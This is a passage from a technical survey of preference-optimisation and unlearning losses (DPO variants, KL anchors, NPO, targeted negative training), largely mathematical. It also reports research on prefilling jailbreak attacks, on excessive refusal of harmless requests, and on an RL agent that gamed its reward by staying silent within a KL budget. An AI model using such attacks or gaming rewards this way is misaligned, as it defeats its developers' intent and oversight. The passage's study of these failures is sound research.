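The last term is zero when the preferred response is at least as likely as it is under the reference model. When the preferred response is less likely than that, the term multiplies the upward push on its log-probability by 1 + λ and leaves the push on the rejected response's log-probability unchanged. This directly addresses the second test of safety but doesn't guarantee that the method passes it. *Rethinking DPO* points out that the loss can still reach its minimum by driving the rejected response's probability to zero, whatever non-zero probability the preferred response has.

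The same paper compared these losses on a small network with four prompts and four possible responses to each, two of which were bystanders. DPO and DPO-Positive both failed to suppress some bystanders. DPO-Positive stopped the preferred responses from falling, but for one prompt the preferred response barely rose. DPO with a full supervised loss suppressed the bystanders and raised the preferred responses.

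The full supervised loss and DPO-Positive both made preferred responses more likely in a half-billion-parameter language model trained for 100 passes over a small dataset. The full supervised loss pushed the probability of those responses towards 1 and moved the model far from the reference, while DPO-Positive kept it close. The differences were small on a test of instruction following, where a 7-billion-parameter model scored 72.7 with DPO, 72.5 with DPO-Positive and 73.5 with the full supervised loss, from one training run each.

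The weight of the supervised term is hard to choose. *Rethinking DPO* calculates that at common settings (β = 0.1 and a weight of 1), the supervised term pushes on the preferred response at least ten times as strongly as the DPO term does. At weights of 0.1 or less, the combined loss behaves much like plain DPO. Pang and colleagues settled on a weight of 1 for mathematics. For general chat, *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) tried five weights from 0.01 to 0.5 and got the best results at 0.03. The weight that works best on a benchmark may be too small to keep preferred responses from losing probability.

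The latest comparison shows how much a supervised term can reduce performance. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, trained three models on the same chat preferences. They also tested their own term, which penalises any change in the combined probability of the preferred and rejected responses, so that probability taken from one goes to the other. The table gives each model's win rate in percent against GPT-4, adjusted for answer length, with the change in average score on seven knowledge and reasoning benchmarks in brackets.

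| Training | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | OLMo-7B-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2 | 18.8 | 4.5 |
| DPO | 23.7 (−2.8) | 21.7 (−3.3) | 9.0 (−1.6) |
| DPO with supervised loss | 20.1 (+3.9) | 4.1 (+0.5) | 2.7 (−4.9) |
| DPO-Positive | 18.2 (+0.8) | 15.9 (+1.4) | 4.4 (+1.3) |
| DPO with conserved total | 25.5 (−1.0) | 25.0 (+3.0) | 9.9 (+0.7) |

Both positive terms usually protected general ability better than DPO did, but they gave worse answers than DPO for all three models. With the supervised loss, two models answered worse than before any training. That loss makes a model imitate the dataset's answers, which are not always better than its own, so raising the probability of labelled good answers doesn't guarantee good behaviour. The conserved total gave better answers than the supervised loss. However, it uses length-adjusted probabilities, so it only approximately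 preserves the share left for bystanders.

Im and colleagues also found that likelihood displacement is concentrated in a few tokens. Under DPO, the log-probability of most tokens in the Llama model changed by less than 2.5, but the largest drop for a single token in a response was typically about 10. One token can therefore make a response thousands of times less likely, even though the model would still write most of the rest. This helps explain how DPO improves answers while the preferred responses lose probability.

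*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports similarly mixed results for DPO with a supervised retention term. The term holds up the likelihood of preferred responses, but models still get worse at some tasks.

In video generation, the supervised term can keep training from collapsing. *Reg-DPO* (Du, Gong and colleagues, 2025) used real videos as good examples and the model's own videos as bad ones. These models learn by reducing prediction error, but under DPO the errors on good and bad videos can grow together. In the paper's experiments, DPO training often collapsed and produced blurred, grid-like images, while adding a supervised loss on the real videos kept it stable. The weight of this loss equals the current strength of the DPO push, so the upward push on good videos is always twice the downward push on bad ones, and both shrink together.

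### Refusals in safety training

Safety training has a natural positive example, because a refusal is usually an acceptable answer to a harmful request. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* that DPO teaches refusal poorly because it stops raising the refusal's probability once the gap to the harmful answer is wide enough. They instead use a supervised loss to train the model to refuse, even after the first few words of a harmful answer, and a separate push-down loss to lower the harmful answer's probability. The push-down loss has less effect as that answer becomes unlikely relative to the reference model. Another supervised loss, on ordinary instructions, protects general ability.

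The main test was a prefilling attack, in which the attacker writes the start of a harmful answer and lets the model continue. It succeeded against the original Llama-3-8B model 54.7% of the time. DPO cut this to 21.0%, supervision without push-down to 7.1%, and the combined method to 5.5%. Most of the protection against this attack therefore came from supervision. Push-down contributed more against an attack that adds an optimised string to the prompt, which succeeded 14.3% of the time with supervision alone and 9.3% with the combined method. Neither helped much against attacks spread over several turns, which succeeded 48.9% of the time, down from 52.1%.

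A model can look safe by refusing everything, so it is useful to check whether training also changed its responses to harmless requests. On a test for excessive refusal, the original model refused 40.9% of requests, compared with 40.7% for the model trained with the combined method and 45.6% for the one trained with DPO. A variant that gave extra weight to important refusal words such as "cannot" cut the success rate of prefilling attacks to 3.4%, but it refused 44.0% of requests on the same test. The effect of the supervised term can therefore spread too far, in this case by making refusals of harmless requests more likely.

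### Learning from a full teacher distribution

Training on a teacher's full distribution, rather than on one sample, gives the bystanders targets too. If the teacher gives token i the probability q_i, the supervised term becomes −Σ q_i log p_i. This term contributes q_i − p_i to the change in token i's logit, so it raises a bystander's logit if the teacher gives that token a higher probability than the student does, and lowers it if the teacher gives a lower one.

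Combining this with the unlikelihood term gives a simple optimum. The bad token ends at

p_b = q_b / (1 + α)

and the other tokens share the remainder in proportion to the teacher's probabilities. Suppose the teacher gives three acceptable tokens 0.60, 0.25 and 0.10 and the bad token 0.05. With α = 1, the optimum is 0.616, 0.257, 0.103 and 0.025. Push-down has halved the bad token and spread the proceeds evenly, with no squeezing. With gradient ascent instead of unlikelihood, the combined loss is bounded only if α is no larger than q_b, here 0.05. A full distribution can therefore contain gradient ascent, but only a very weak dose of it.

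This is the best theoretical case for a positive term, and it depends on the teacher's probabilities being good ones. It also depends on how the student learns from them. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, prove that a student can get worse by moving towards a better teacher if it minimises reverse KL to that teacher. The following example shows how. Three answers have rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the last two rows show the result of one small idealised step towards the teacher:

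| | Excellent | Mediocre | Bad | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.375 |
| Teacher | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.705 |
| Student after a forward KL step | 0.115 | 0.586 | 0.299 | 0.408 |
| Student after a reverse KL step | 0.082 | 0.540 | 0.377 | 0.352 |

The teacher gives the bad answer slightly less probability than the student does, but the reverse KL step makes that answer more likely. Reverse KL depends on the ratio between the two models' probabilities, and the largest mismatch is on the mediocre answer. The step sharply cuts the mediocre answer's probability, and some of the freed probability goes to the bad answer. The forward KL step moves each probability a tenth of the way to the teacher's, so the average reward does too. Agrawal and colleagues prove that this improvement holds generally for small idealised steps towards a better teacher.

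Several methods from late 2026 add a negative signal to a full positive teacher. *On-Policy Distillation with Negative-Policy Rollouts* (Hwang, Han and colleagues, 2026) leaves the loss unchanged and uses a weaker model to write some of the training text. The positive teacher then scores that text, and training suppresses tokens to which the weaker model gives more probability than the teacher does. *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation via Dual-Branch Supervision* (2026) compares the student with a strong and a weak teacher, token by token. It pushes a token down only if the strong teacher gives it less probability than the student does and the weak teacher gives it more, so it never pushes down a token that the strong teacher would raise.

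In *Tiny Evidence Region Localization with Selective Contrastive On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Pang, Xu and Teng (2026) applied positive supervision at every token and negative supervision selectively. They trained a model to answer questions about small details in images. The positive teacher was the same model given an enlarged crop of the relevant area, and the negative teacher was the same model given the image with that area blurred. The student answered from the ordinary image. Training pulled the student towards the positive teacher at every token, but pushed it away from the negative teacher only where the two teachers had different most likely tokens and their distributions differed by more than a set amount. The push stopped once the student was further from the negative teacher than from the positive one by a margin m.

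The table gives average accuracy on four benchmarks for two sizes of the Qwen3.5 model:

| Training | 0.8 billion parameters | 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.1% | 67.3% |
| Positive teacher only | 60.8% | 66.6% |
| Both teachers at every token | 59.3% | 69.1% |
| Positive everywhere, negative at selected tokens | 64.1% | 72.2% |

In the larger model, the researchers also replaced the negative teacher with extra weight on the positive teacher at the selected tokens. This averaged 62.1% on three of the benchmarks, compared with 66.3% for the full method, so the gain did not come merely from stronger supervision.

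The choice of margin mattered even more. In the smaller model, average accuracy on those three benchmarks was 56.4% with m = 0.5 and 54.2% with m = 0.6, but only 38.6% with m = 0.7, far below the untrained model's 52.6%. Pang, Xu and Teng attribute the fall to unnecessary push-down on tokens that were already good enough. It may have been so abrupt because of how they measured distance. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure related to KL that cannot exceed 0.693 when computed with natural logarithms. If they used natural logarithms, as is usual, the student could never reach a margin of 0.7, and the push-down at the selected tokens would never switch off, even with a positive teacher at every position.

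## The view that a KL anchor makes push-down safe, and how much an anchor can promise

A KL anchor needs only a frozen copy of the model as a reference, whereas a positive teacher has to supply good outputs for the model to imitate. Supporters of anchoring argue that most of what the reference model does is already acceptable, so the safest update removes the bad outputs and changes as little else as possible. In an idealised calculation, a KL anchor produces this kind of update.

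### The anchored optimum

Let B be a set of bad outputs and π(B) the total probability that the trained model π gives them. Suppose that each bad output costs c, as it would in reinforcement learning with a reward of −c, and that a reverse-KL anchor has weight β:

loss = c · π(B) + β · KL(π ‖ reference)

To find the minimum, take the reference model, multiply the probability of every output in B by exp(−c/β), and divide all the probabilities by their new total, Z. Call the result π*. The loss then equals

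β · KL(π ‖ π*) − β log Z

Z does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero only when π matches π*, so π* is the only optimum.

If B starts at 20%, c is 2 and β is 1, the bad outputs keep a weight of 0.2 × 0.135 = 0.027. Z is then 0.827, and B ends at 3.3%. Every output outside B becomes 1.21 times as likely. The ratio between any two of them stays the same, so there is no squeezing.

Flawed outputs that are not in B also become 21% more likely. A flaw that appeared in 1% of responses now appears in 1.2%, which, strictly speaking, fails the third test of safety. The increase cannot exceed 25%, however large c becomes, because B started with only 20% of the probability.

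A forward-KL anchor with the same weights also preserves the ratios, but it leaves B at 7.0% because the divergence grows without limit as π(B) approaches zero. Other penalties that depend only on π(B), including the unlikelihood loss on a single token, also preserve the ratios whenever an optimum exists. This is because, for any fixed value of π(B), both KL divergences are smallest when all the other outputs stay in proportion.

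Reinforcement learning usually gives such a reason, because acceptable outputs earn different rewards. The optimum multiplies probabilities by exp(reward/β), so two outputs that start equally likely but whose rewards differ by 5β end up with odds of 148 to 1. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) proves a version of this for "strategies", groups of solutions that training reinforces or suppresses together. For any fixed β, a large enough gap between the best and second-best rewards moves nearly all the probability to one strategy. In the paper's experiments on competition mathematics, accuracy under GRPO rose and later collapsed abruptly, with or without a KL penalty.

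### Targeted Negative Training

As c grows, the anchored optimum approaches the reference model with B deleted and the remaining probabilities rescaled. Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi (2024), in *Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training*, call this the minimal targeted update. It has the smallest reverse KL to the reference of any distribution that assigns zero probability to B.

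Removing an output b with reference probability p_b makes every other output 1/(1 − p_b) times as likely, so the distance is a reverse KL of exactly −log(1 − p_b), while the forward KL is infinite. For a token with a probability of 5%, the reverse KL is 0.051 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms).

The earlier four-token example used this update as its standard of comparison. Zhang and colleagues train towards it directly:

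1. The original model writes outputs, and people or a program flag the bad tokens in them.
2. At each flagged position, the original model supplies its full next-token distribution. The method sets the flagged token's probability to zero and rescales the rest, and the result is the target.
3. At every other position, the target is the original distribution unchanged.
4. Training minimises the KL divergence between the model and the target at all positions.

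The push-down term and the anchor are thus a single term, which cannot fall below zero. The order in which tokens are deleted doesn't affect the target, since deleting one and then another gives the same distribution as deleting both at once.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on T5, a 2019 model with 220 million parameters. One version wrote news summaries, and 21% of them contained names or other details missing from the article. Another replied to online comments, and 8.2% of its replies contained toxic words. The baselines combined a push-down loss on flagged tokens with the ordinary supervised loss on all other tokens. Without the supervised loss, they produced only disfluent text after a few steps.

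The table shows results for the comment replies at settings that cut toxicity by at least 75%. Similarity is the BLEU score, which measures word overlap with the original model's replies and is 100 for identical text.

| Training | Similarity | Toxic replies | Stray question marks | Repeated words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 8.2% | 4 | 16 |
| Gradient ascent with supervised loss | 13.6 | 1.8% | 136 | 287 |
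| Unlikelihood with supervised loss | 37.1 | 1.7% | 1,122 | 23 |
| Targeted, forward KL | 61.1 | 1.9% | 3 | 33 |
| Targeted, reverse KL on flagged tokens and forward KL elsewhere | 60.2 | 1.0% | 3 | 21 |

The original model produced "I'm sorry, but I'm not a troll." After unlikelihood training, the reply became "I'm sorry, but I'm not a ?? inbot." The stray question marks show where some of the removed probability went. One targeted variant produced "joker" in place of "troll". The baselines' positive term supervised other positions and gave no replacement for "troll". The targeted method specifies a full distribution at the flagged position, and no one has to write a better answer.

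The results for summaries were less one-sided. At a 75% reduction in made-up details, the best targeted variant was no closer to the original than unlikelihood (49.2 against 50.3), though it introduced far fewer stray question marks (67 against 324). In a model with 1 billion parameters, it was difficult to remove more than about half of the made-up details with the targeted methods. Zhang and colleagues also warn that similar bad words that nobody flagged can become more common. This follows from the formula, because deletion and rescaling raise the probability of every remaining token.

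### Negative Self-Distillation

Targeted Negative Training needs someone to flag bad tokens. Pei and colleagues replace the flags with a negative teacher and use a KL term to keep the model from drifting. The model solves a mathematics problem, then reads its solution and writes a short description of a student with a bad habit that would spoil that reasoning, such as skipping a particular check. A frozen copy of the original model serves as the negative teacher when it is given this description and as the reference model when it is not.

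The difference between the two frozen models determines which tokens training pushes down. For each token in the student's solution, the method computes a gate:

G = max(0, p_neg − p_ref)

Here p_neg and p_ref are the probabilities that the negative teacher and the reference model give the token. If the description does not make the token more likely, G is zero and the token escapes the penalty. This protects most ordinary words, which are about equally likely under both. Where G is positive, the penalty is

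G / (2 − p)

where p is the student's own probability for the token. Pei and colleagues obtain this by passing the unlikelihood loss through a sigmoid, so it stays between G/2 and G. The slope with respect to the token's logit is G · p(1 − p)/(2 − p)², which peaks at G/8 when p is two thirds and falls to zero as p approaches 1. The slope of plain unlikelihood would be G · p, largest for tokens the model is almost certain of. Many of those are punctuation marks and other routine tokens that training should leave alone.

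The last term is based on forward KL to the reference model and has a weight of only 0.01. Training used the problems in a standard mathematics dataset without their answers. Across seven benchmarks, average accuracy rose by 2.3, 7.5 and 6.0 percentage points for Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Self-distillation from a teacher that had seen the correct solution added 1.1, 1.0 and 0.3 points. On the 2026 edition of AIME, a difficult school competition, the 4-billion-parameter model rose from 17.9% to 29.2%. Its use of expressions such as "wait" or "let me check" rose from 3.6 to 7.5 times per response, while self-distillation reduced it to 2.2.

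Those figures come from the models' quick-answer mode. When the 4-billion-parameter model reasoned at length before answering, the average gain was 3.0 points, and more than half of it came from a single benchmark. The content of the negative prompt also mattered less than the method's rationale suggests. A random Wikipedia passage, added to the problem as useless context, worked nearly as well as the tailored description of a careless student. The gate may therefore select tokens typical of a distracted model as much as specific reasoning errors.

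The main evidence for the anchor is an ablation on the 4-billion-parameter model. Without the KL term, the student's distance from the reference oscillated sharply. The average gate value rose, then dropped steeply around step 120, when the KL measurement also collapsed. Pei and colleagues conclude that the model had drifted so far that the gate no longer identified useful tokens. The two frozen models evaluate text that the student writes, and their comparison means little once that text no longer resembles their own. The gated, bounded push-down loss alone therefore did not keep this training stable. The ablation did not test whether supervision on good solutions would have stabilised it equally well.

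### Losses that an anchor cannot bound

The anchored optimum exists because the penalty c · π(B) cannot fall below zero. Gradient ascent with push-down weight α uses the loss α log p_b, which has no lower bound. Adding a reverse-KL anchor does not create one for any choice of β, because the anchor's penalty for removing b entirely is only −β log(1 − ref_b), where ref_b is b's reference probability. For a token with a reference probability of 5%, that penalty is 0.051β.

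Forward KL does grow without limit as b vanishes, at the rate −β · ref_b · log p_b. It keeps the loss bounded only if

β · ref_b ≥ α

For a token at 5% and a push-down weight of 1, β must be at least 20. At β = 40, the token would settle at 2.6%. Rarer tokens need a larger β, so a value that is safe for one bad output can be far too small for another.

The table returns to the four-token example and shows three steps of size 1 with α = β = 1.

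| | A | B | C | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.600 | 0.250 | 0.100 | 0.050 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.895 | 0.082 | 0.022 | 0.0005 |
| With reverse-KL anchor | 0.854 | 0.116 | 0.029 | 0.0006 |
| With forward-KL anchor | 0.845 | 0.123 | 0.031 | 0.0007 |
| Minimal targeted update | 0.632 | 0.263 | 0.105 | 0 |

At this weight, both anchors slow but don't prevent the concentration of probability on A. Under forward KL, every step adds exactly 0.60, 0.25 and 0.10 to the logits of A, B and C and subtracts 0.95 from the bad token's, so A's probability approaches 1. It also approaches 1 under reverse KL.

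A heavier anchor does better. With β = 10 and small steps, A, B and C settle at about 0.67, 0.26 and 0.08 under reverse KL, and 0.65, 0.26 and 0.09 under forward KL, fairly close to the minimal targeted update. But the bad token's logit still falls at every step, which in a real network can damage answers to other prompts. Supporters of anchoring can reply that gradient ascent causes this, and that a push-down term with a lower limit avoids it.

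### What a KL budget permits

Developers often treat a small KL divergence as evidence that a model has changed little. The divergence between two models is at least as large as the divergence between their probabilities for any one event, such as "the response contains a threat". A limit on total KL therefore limits how likely the event can become. The table gives the maximum probability for an event that the reference model produces once in 10,000 responses.

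| KL budget for the whole response | Highest probability, reverse KL | Highest probability, forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 nats | 0.38% | 1.1% |
| 0.1 nats | 2.3% | 9.6% |
| 1 nat | 16% | 63% |
| 5 nats | 62% | 99.3% |

A budget of 1 nat lets the event become about 1,600 times as likely under reverse KL and 6,300 times as likely under forward KL. Being rarer at the start gives little protection, since an event that starts at one in a million can still reach about 9.5% under the same reverse-KL budget.

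A small KL per token can also allow a large change in the whole response, because the KL of a response is the expected sum of the divergences at its tokens. An average of 0.01 nats per token over 500 tokens adds up to 5 nats. This divergence need not be spread evenly, so most of it can fall on a few tokens that change the course of the response.

Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, observed this in an experiment with Mixtral, a 2023 model. They trained an agent to write a teacher's lines in a conversation and had the original model write the student's. The agent earned reward when a classifier rated the student's replies as positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The policy's design guaranteed that the agent stayed within a fixed reverse-KL budget for each 256-token conversation.

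With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing, which made the student say nothing too. It used much of this budget near the start. After a few empty turns, the original model also predicted more silence, so staying silent added almost no KL. With 10 nats, the agent also moved toward silence but couldn't sustain it as well. A language model judge preferred the original model's conversations to the agent's in 85% of comparisons at 10 nats and 89% at 20. In longer conversations with the same total budget, empty replies were at least as frequent, even though the average KL per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to monitor the total KL.

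These budgets describe the worst case, and whether training reaches it depends on what the loss rewards. Cohen's agent had an incentive to seek out an unusual behaviour, but a loss that only penalises B creates no such incentive. At its anchored optimum, any bystander is at most 1/(1 − ref_B) times as likely as under the reference, where ref_B is the reference probability of B.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows that if a reward has rare but enormous errors, a model can score very highly at a low KL without doing anything useful. Suppose an output with a probability of one in a million has a mistaken reward of 10,000. Raising that probability to 0.1% adds about 10 to the average reward and only 0.006 nats of KL. This can't happen with a bounded reward, such as a fixed penalty on bad outputs.

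A sufficiently small divergence does give one firm guarantee. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training*, derive a threshold below which the model's most likely token cannot change. Their derivation uses an approximation for small changes, but the threshold is easy to calculate exactly for a single prediction. If the top two tokens have probabilities a and b, the smallest reverse KL that makes them equal is

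−log(1 − (√a − √b)²)

For tokens A and B with probabilities 0.60 and 0.25, the threshold is 0.078 nats. Below it, A remains the most likely token. But this guarantee applies to a single prediction, and training usually penalises an average over many. The average can be far below 0.078 while the divergence at a few positions is well above it. The threshold also shrinks quickly as the two tokens' probabilities get closer, and they are often close where a response could reasonably continue in more than one way.

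### Recovering from collapse

An anchor should pull the model back if it drifts too far. Reverse KL does this poorly once the model has collapsed onto one token. Garber and Tirer (2026), in *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning*, compare the slopes of the two divergences with respect to token i's logit:

| Anchor | Slope for token i |
|---|---|
| Reverse KL | p_i · (log[p_i / ref_i] − KL) |
| Forward KL | p_i − ref_i |

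Suppose push-down training has moved the four-token model to 0.999 for A and 0.0005, 0.0003 and 0.0002 for the others. The slope for A is 0.399 under forward KL and 0.006 under reverse KL. For B, C and the bad token, the reverse-KL slope is tiny because it is multiplied by p_i, which is itself tiny. For A, the slope is tiny because it depends on the difference between A's log ratio and the KL. The KL is the average log ratio weighted by the model's probabilities, and A has almost all the weight, so the two are nearly equal.

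Reverse KL also penalizes this kind of collapse only lightly. The penalty for complete collapse onto A is −log 0.60, or 0.51 nats. The squeezing effect moves probability to the most likely token, where the penalty for collapse is smallest. If that token already had a probability of 0.95, the penalty for collapsing onto it would be 0.05 nats.

Garber and Tirer tested the two directions of KL in unlearning, using a masked diffusion model, which fills in hidden tokens in any order rather than left to right. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to match an anchor that was not given the question, so that the model would forget the answers. Before unlearning, the model gave the memorised token a probability above 0.99 at 77% of the positions they checked. After nine passes through the data, that share was 19% with reverse KL and 0.9% with forward KL. More training did not close the gap, and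 the reverse-KL results had levelled off by the sixth pass.

With everything else unchanged, forward KL also preserved more of the material the model was meant to keep than reverse KL did. The overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones on that material was 0.64 with forward KL and 0.47 with reverse KL, on a scale from 0 to 1.

This experiment used the anchor to pull a model out of a collapsed state. In push-down training, the anchor is present from the first step, and near the reference model both divergences respond almost equally to small changes. Reverse KL can therefore help prevent a collapse that it could not repair. Once a model has collapsed, returning to an earlier checkpoint is likely to work better than increasing β.

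### Where training measures the anchor

The anchored optimum assumes that the KL term covers every output the model could produce. In practice, training calculates it only on a sample, which for a fixed dataset is the prompts and responses in the data. At points in a response that the sample doesn't cover, the model can drift without adding to the measured KL. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control*, write the standard anchored loss as an average over the training examples. They also find that the anchor and the training task often pull in opposite directions when the new data differ greatly from the original model's behaviour, and they let the anchor move with the model instead of keeping it fixed.

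The choice of training text makes a large difference. Zhang and colleagues repeated their toxicity experiment with comments written by people instead of the model's own replies. They scored each family of methods by how similar its replies stayed to the original model's across different levels of toxicity reduction. Targeted Negative Training scored 73.9 with the model's replies and 41.9 with the human comments. The baselines' score fell from 32.9 to 7.4. Targeted Negative Training compares full distributions at every position in its training text, but that helps less when the model rarely reaches those positions in use.

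Fresh samples from the model in training address much of this problem, because they show what the model currently produces. They still miss rare outputs. A response with a probability of one in 10,000 has about a 90% chance of not appearing in 1,000 samples. They also rarely include acceptable outputs that the model has almost stopped producing.

Estimating the KL from single tokens adds another difficulty. Pei and colleagues avoid the cost of comparing full distributions by computing the following term on each token the student writes:

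p_ref · log(p_ref / p)

They describe it as an estimate of forward KL. But the student samples the token with probability p, so an unbiased estimate would have to divide by p. Without that division, the gradient is that of a supervised loss on the student's own tokens, weighted by their reference probabilities. On average, it changes token i's logit in proportion to

p_i · (ref_i − Σ_j p_j · ref_j)

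A true KL anchor has zero gradient when the two models match, but this term does not. If the student and the reference model both have the original four-token probabilities, the sum is 0.435, so the term raises A and lowers B, C and the bad token. It therefore pushes the student towards the reference model's most likely token rather than its full distribution.

The ablation showed that a weak pull towards tokens with high reference probability kept Negative Self-Distillation stable, but by this formula that pull resembles a positive term as much as an anchor. The result is good evidence that push-down needs something to hold the model in place, but weaker evidence that it must be KL.

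### Faults in the reference model

An anchor preserves the reference model's mistakes along with its abilities. This matters most when the reference model is confidently wrong. Chen and colleagues calculate the result of combining an anchor with a supervised loss on one correct token. The good token's final probability is approximately

(1 + β · ref_good) / (1 + β)

and every other token keeps a share β/(1 + β) of its reference probability. They derive this as an approximation for reverse KL, and it is exact for forward KL.

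In the earlier example of a confident error, the reference model gave 0.90 to the bad token and 0.02 to the good one. With a forward-KL anchor at β = 1, training on the good token brings it to 0.51 and leaves the bad one at 0.45. Adding the unlikelihood loss with weight 1 lowers the bad token to 0.30, still far too high. If β is then reduced to 0.1, with the unlikelihood loss kept, the bad token falls to 0.04 and the good one reaches 0.95. A strong anchor works well when the bad output is a small part of the model's behaviour, but when it is most of that behaviour, the anchor preserves too much of it.

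A tighter anchor can also make safety training less durable. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) compared several anchor strengths during safety training, all strong enough to preserve the model's helpfulness. The models trained with looser anchors had higher safety scores after later fine-tuning.

A subtler problem arises when the reference model itself imitates something trustworthy, such as careful human writers. KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, so the trained model can be close to the reference, and the reference close to the people, without the trained model being close to the people. In a simple example from Cohen and colleagues, the trusted people never take a certain action, but the reference model gives it a small probability because its data cannot rule it out. A trained model that matches the reference exactly has a KL of zero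 to it, yet its reverse KL to the people is infinite.

They argue that this happened in the conversation experiment. A budget of 10 nats can make a behaviour certain if the reference model gives it a probability of at least one in 22,000. Probably fewer than one in 22,000 conversations in the training data had a teacher who kept answering a student with silence. The original model gave this simple behaviour a higher probability than it had among people, and reinforcement learning found it. They also prove that, for an idealised imitator, simple behaviours remain within reach in new situations however much data it has seen.

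Cohen and colleagues still prefer limiting KL to limiting total variation distance, which measures how much probability moves in total. A finite reverse KL at least guarantees that anything impossible under the reference model stays impossible. Their remedy is a more cautious reference model, which gives each action the lowest probability it has under any plausible account of how the trusted people behave. The probabilities then sum to less than one, and the remainder goes to requesting help from a person. If the true account is among the plausible ones, a KL limit relative to this reference is at least as strict as one relative to the people themselves. Computing the method exactly requires too much computation, and in 2024 they knew of no practical approximation.

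## The view that the push-down term itself must be limited

Neither a positive term nor a KL anchor reliably limits how far gradient ascent pushes bad outputs down. Some researchers conclude that developers should fix the push-down term itself, either by using a loss that stops pushing or by pushing down fewer outputs less strongly. Most still add a companion term, but expect it to work only once the push-down term is fixed.

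### Negative Preference Optimization

Negative Preference Optimization (NPO) is the DPO loss without the preferred response. If p is the model's probability of a bad response and ref is the reference model's, then

loss = (2/β) · log(1 + (p/ref)^β)

This loss cannot fall below zero. Its slope with respect to log p is

W = 2p^β / (p^β + ref^β)

For gradient ascent the same slope is always 1, so W is the strength of NPO's push relative to gradient ascent's. W equals 1 at the start, when p = ref, and shrinks as p falls. With β = 1, a response that has become ten times less likely gets 18% of the full push. With β = 0.1, a common setting in DPO, it still gets 89%, and W does not drop to 10% until log p has fallen by 29. As β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

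W never reaches zero, so log p keeps falling, but more and more slowly. Let u be the total fall in log p. Once the response is unlikely, W is close to 2 · exp(−βu), and a step of size 1 adds roughly that amount to u. After t steps, u is about (1/β) · log(2βt). Taking ten times as many steps adds only about 2.3/β to u, whereas under gradient ascent it multiplies u by ten.

The weight changes the speed of the update and leaves its direction alone. The table applies three steps of size 1 to the four-token example:

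| | A | B | C | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.600 | 0.250 | 0.100 | 0.050 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.895 | 0.082 | 0.022 | 0.0005 |
| NPO, β = 0.1 | 0.881 | 0.092 | 0.026 | 0.0007 |
| NPO, β = 1 | 0.780 | 0.164 | 0.052 | 0.005 |

All three versions concentrate probability on A. NPO with β = 1 does less damage because it moves the model a shorter distance along nearly the same path. With β = 0.1, NPO hardly differs from gradient ascent over so few steps.

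AdamW partly cancels this slowdown but not the differences between examples, so NPO still gives more weight to answers the model has not unlearned than to those it has.

The *TOFU* experiments are the best evidence that the push-down term must be fixed first. *Negative Preference Optimization* reports that only the NPO variants passed the statistical test for meaningful forgetting when the model had to forget 5% of the authors. Gradient ascent failed even with a supervised loss on the authors the model was supposed to remember. At 10%, only NPO combined with that loss passed while largely preserving general ability, so the supervised loss mattered too.

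The retain loss also improved forgetting, which got better as the loss's weight rose from 0 to 2 and worse again by 5. The paper conjectures that the retain loss preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts, so the model responds as one without that knowledge would. With larger retain weights, NPO combined with the retain loss could make the model forget 50% and even 90% of the authors.

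NPO thus addresses the first test of safety, and it delays the collapse that makes a model fail the third. It has no term that selects a replacement for the removed answer. *Simplicity Prevails* (2024) also criticises NPO's dependence on the reference model, which it calls reference model bias. In one form of this problem, every response starts with W = 1, so a text the model has barely memorised gets as strong a first push as one it has memorised fully.

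### DPO-Shift

In preference training, pushing down the rejected response can drag the preferred one down with it, because the two often share words and structure. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, reduce this effect by multiplying the rejected response's term by a factor f between 0 and 1:

loss = −log σ(r_good − f · r_bad)

As before, r = β log(p / ref) for each response.

The trade-off follows from a single small update. Let a and b be the squared lengths of the gradients of log p_good and log p_bad, and let c be their inner product, which is positive when the same parameter change raises both responses. Apart from a common multiplier, the update changes log p_good by a − fc and log p_bad by c − fb. The table uses a = 1, b = 4 and c = 1.5:

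| f | Preferred response | Rejected response | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | −0.50 | −2.50 | +2.00 |
| 0.5 | +0.25 | −0.50 | +0.75 |
| 0.3 | +0.55 | +0.30 | +0.25 |

DPO widens the gap between the preferred and rejected responses fastest, but the preferred response becomes less likely. At f = 0.5, the preferred response becomes more likely and the gap grows more slowly. At f = 0.3, the rejected response also becomes more likely, which fails the first test.

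Yang and colleagues prove the general version. Compared with one DPO update, a DPO-Shift update changes the preferred response's log-probability by an amount proportional to (1 − f)c, and the gap by an amount proportional to (1 − f)(c − b). They measured these quantities for Llama 3-8B on held-out preference pairs and found that reducing f would help the preferred response in 71% of pairs and narrow the gap in 82%.

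A factor f only slightly below 1 can have a large effect over a whole training run. Suppose log p falls by the same amount d for both responses. The DPO loss doesn't change, because the gap stays the same. With f = 0.95, the quantity inside the sigmoid falls by 0.05βd, so the loss rises and training discourages the joint decline. With f = 1.05, the loss falls, so training encourages the decline, however far it goes. When Yang and colleagues tried f = 1.05, the model soon produced unreadable text.

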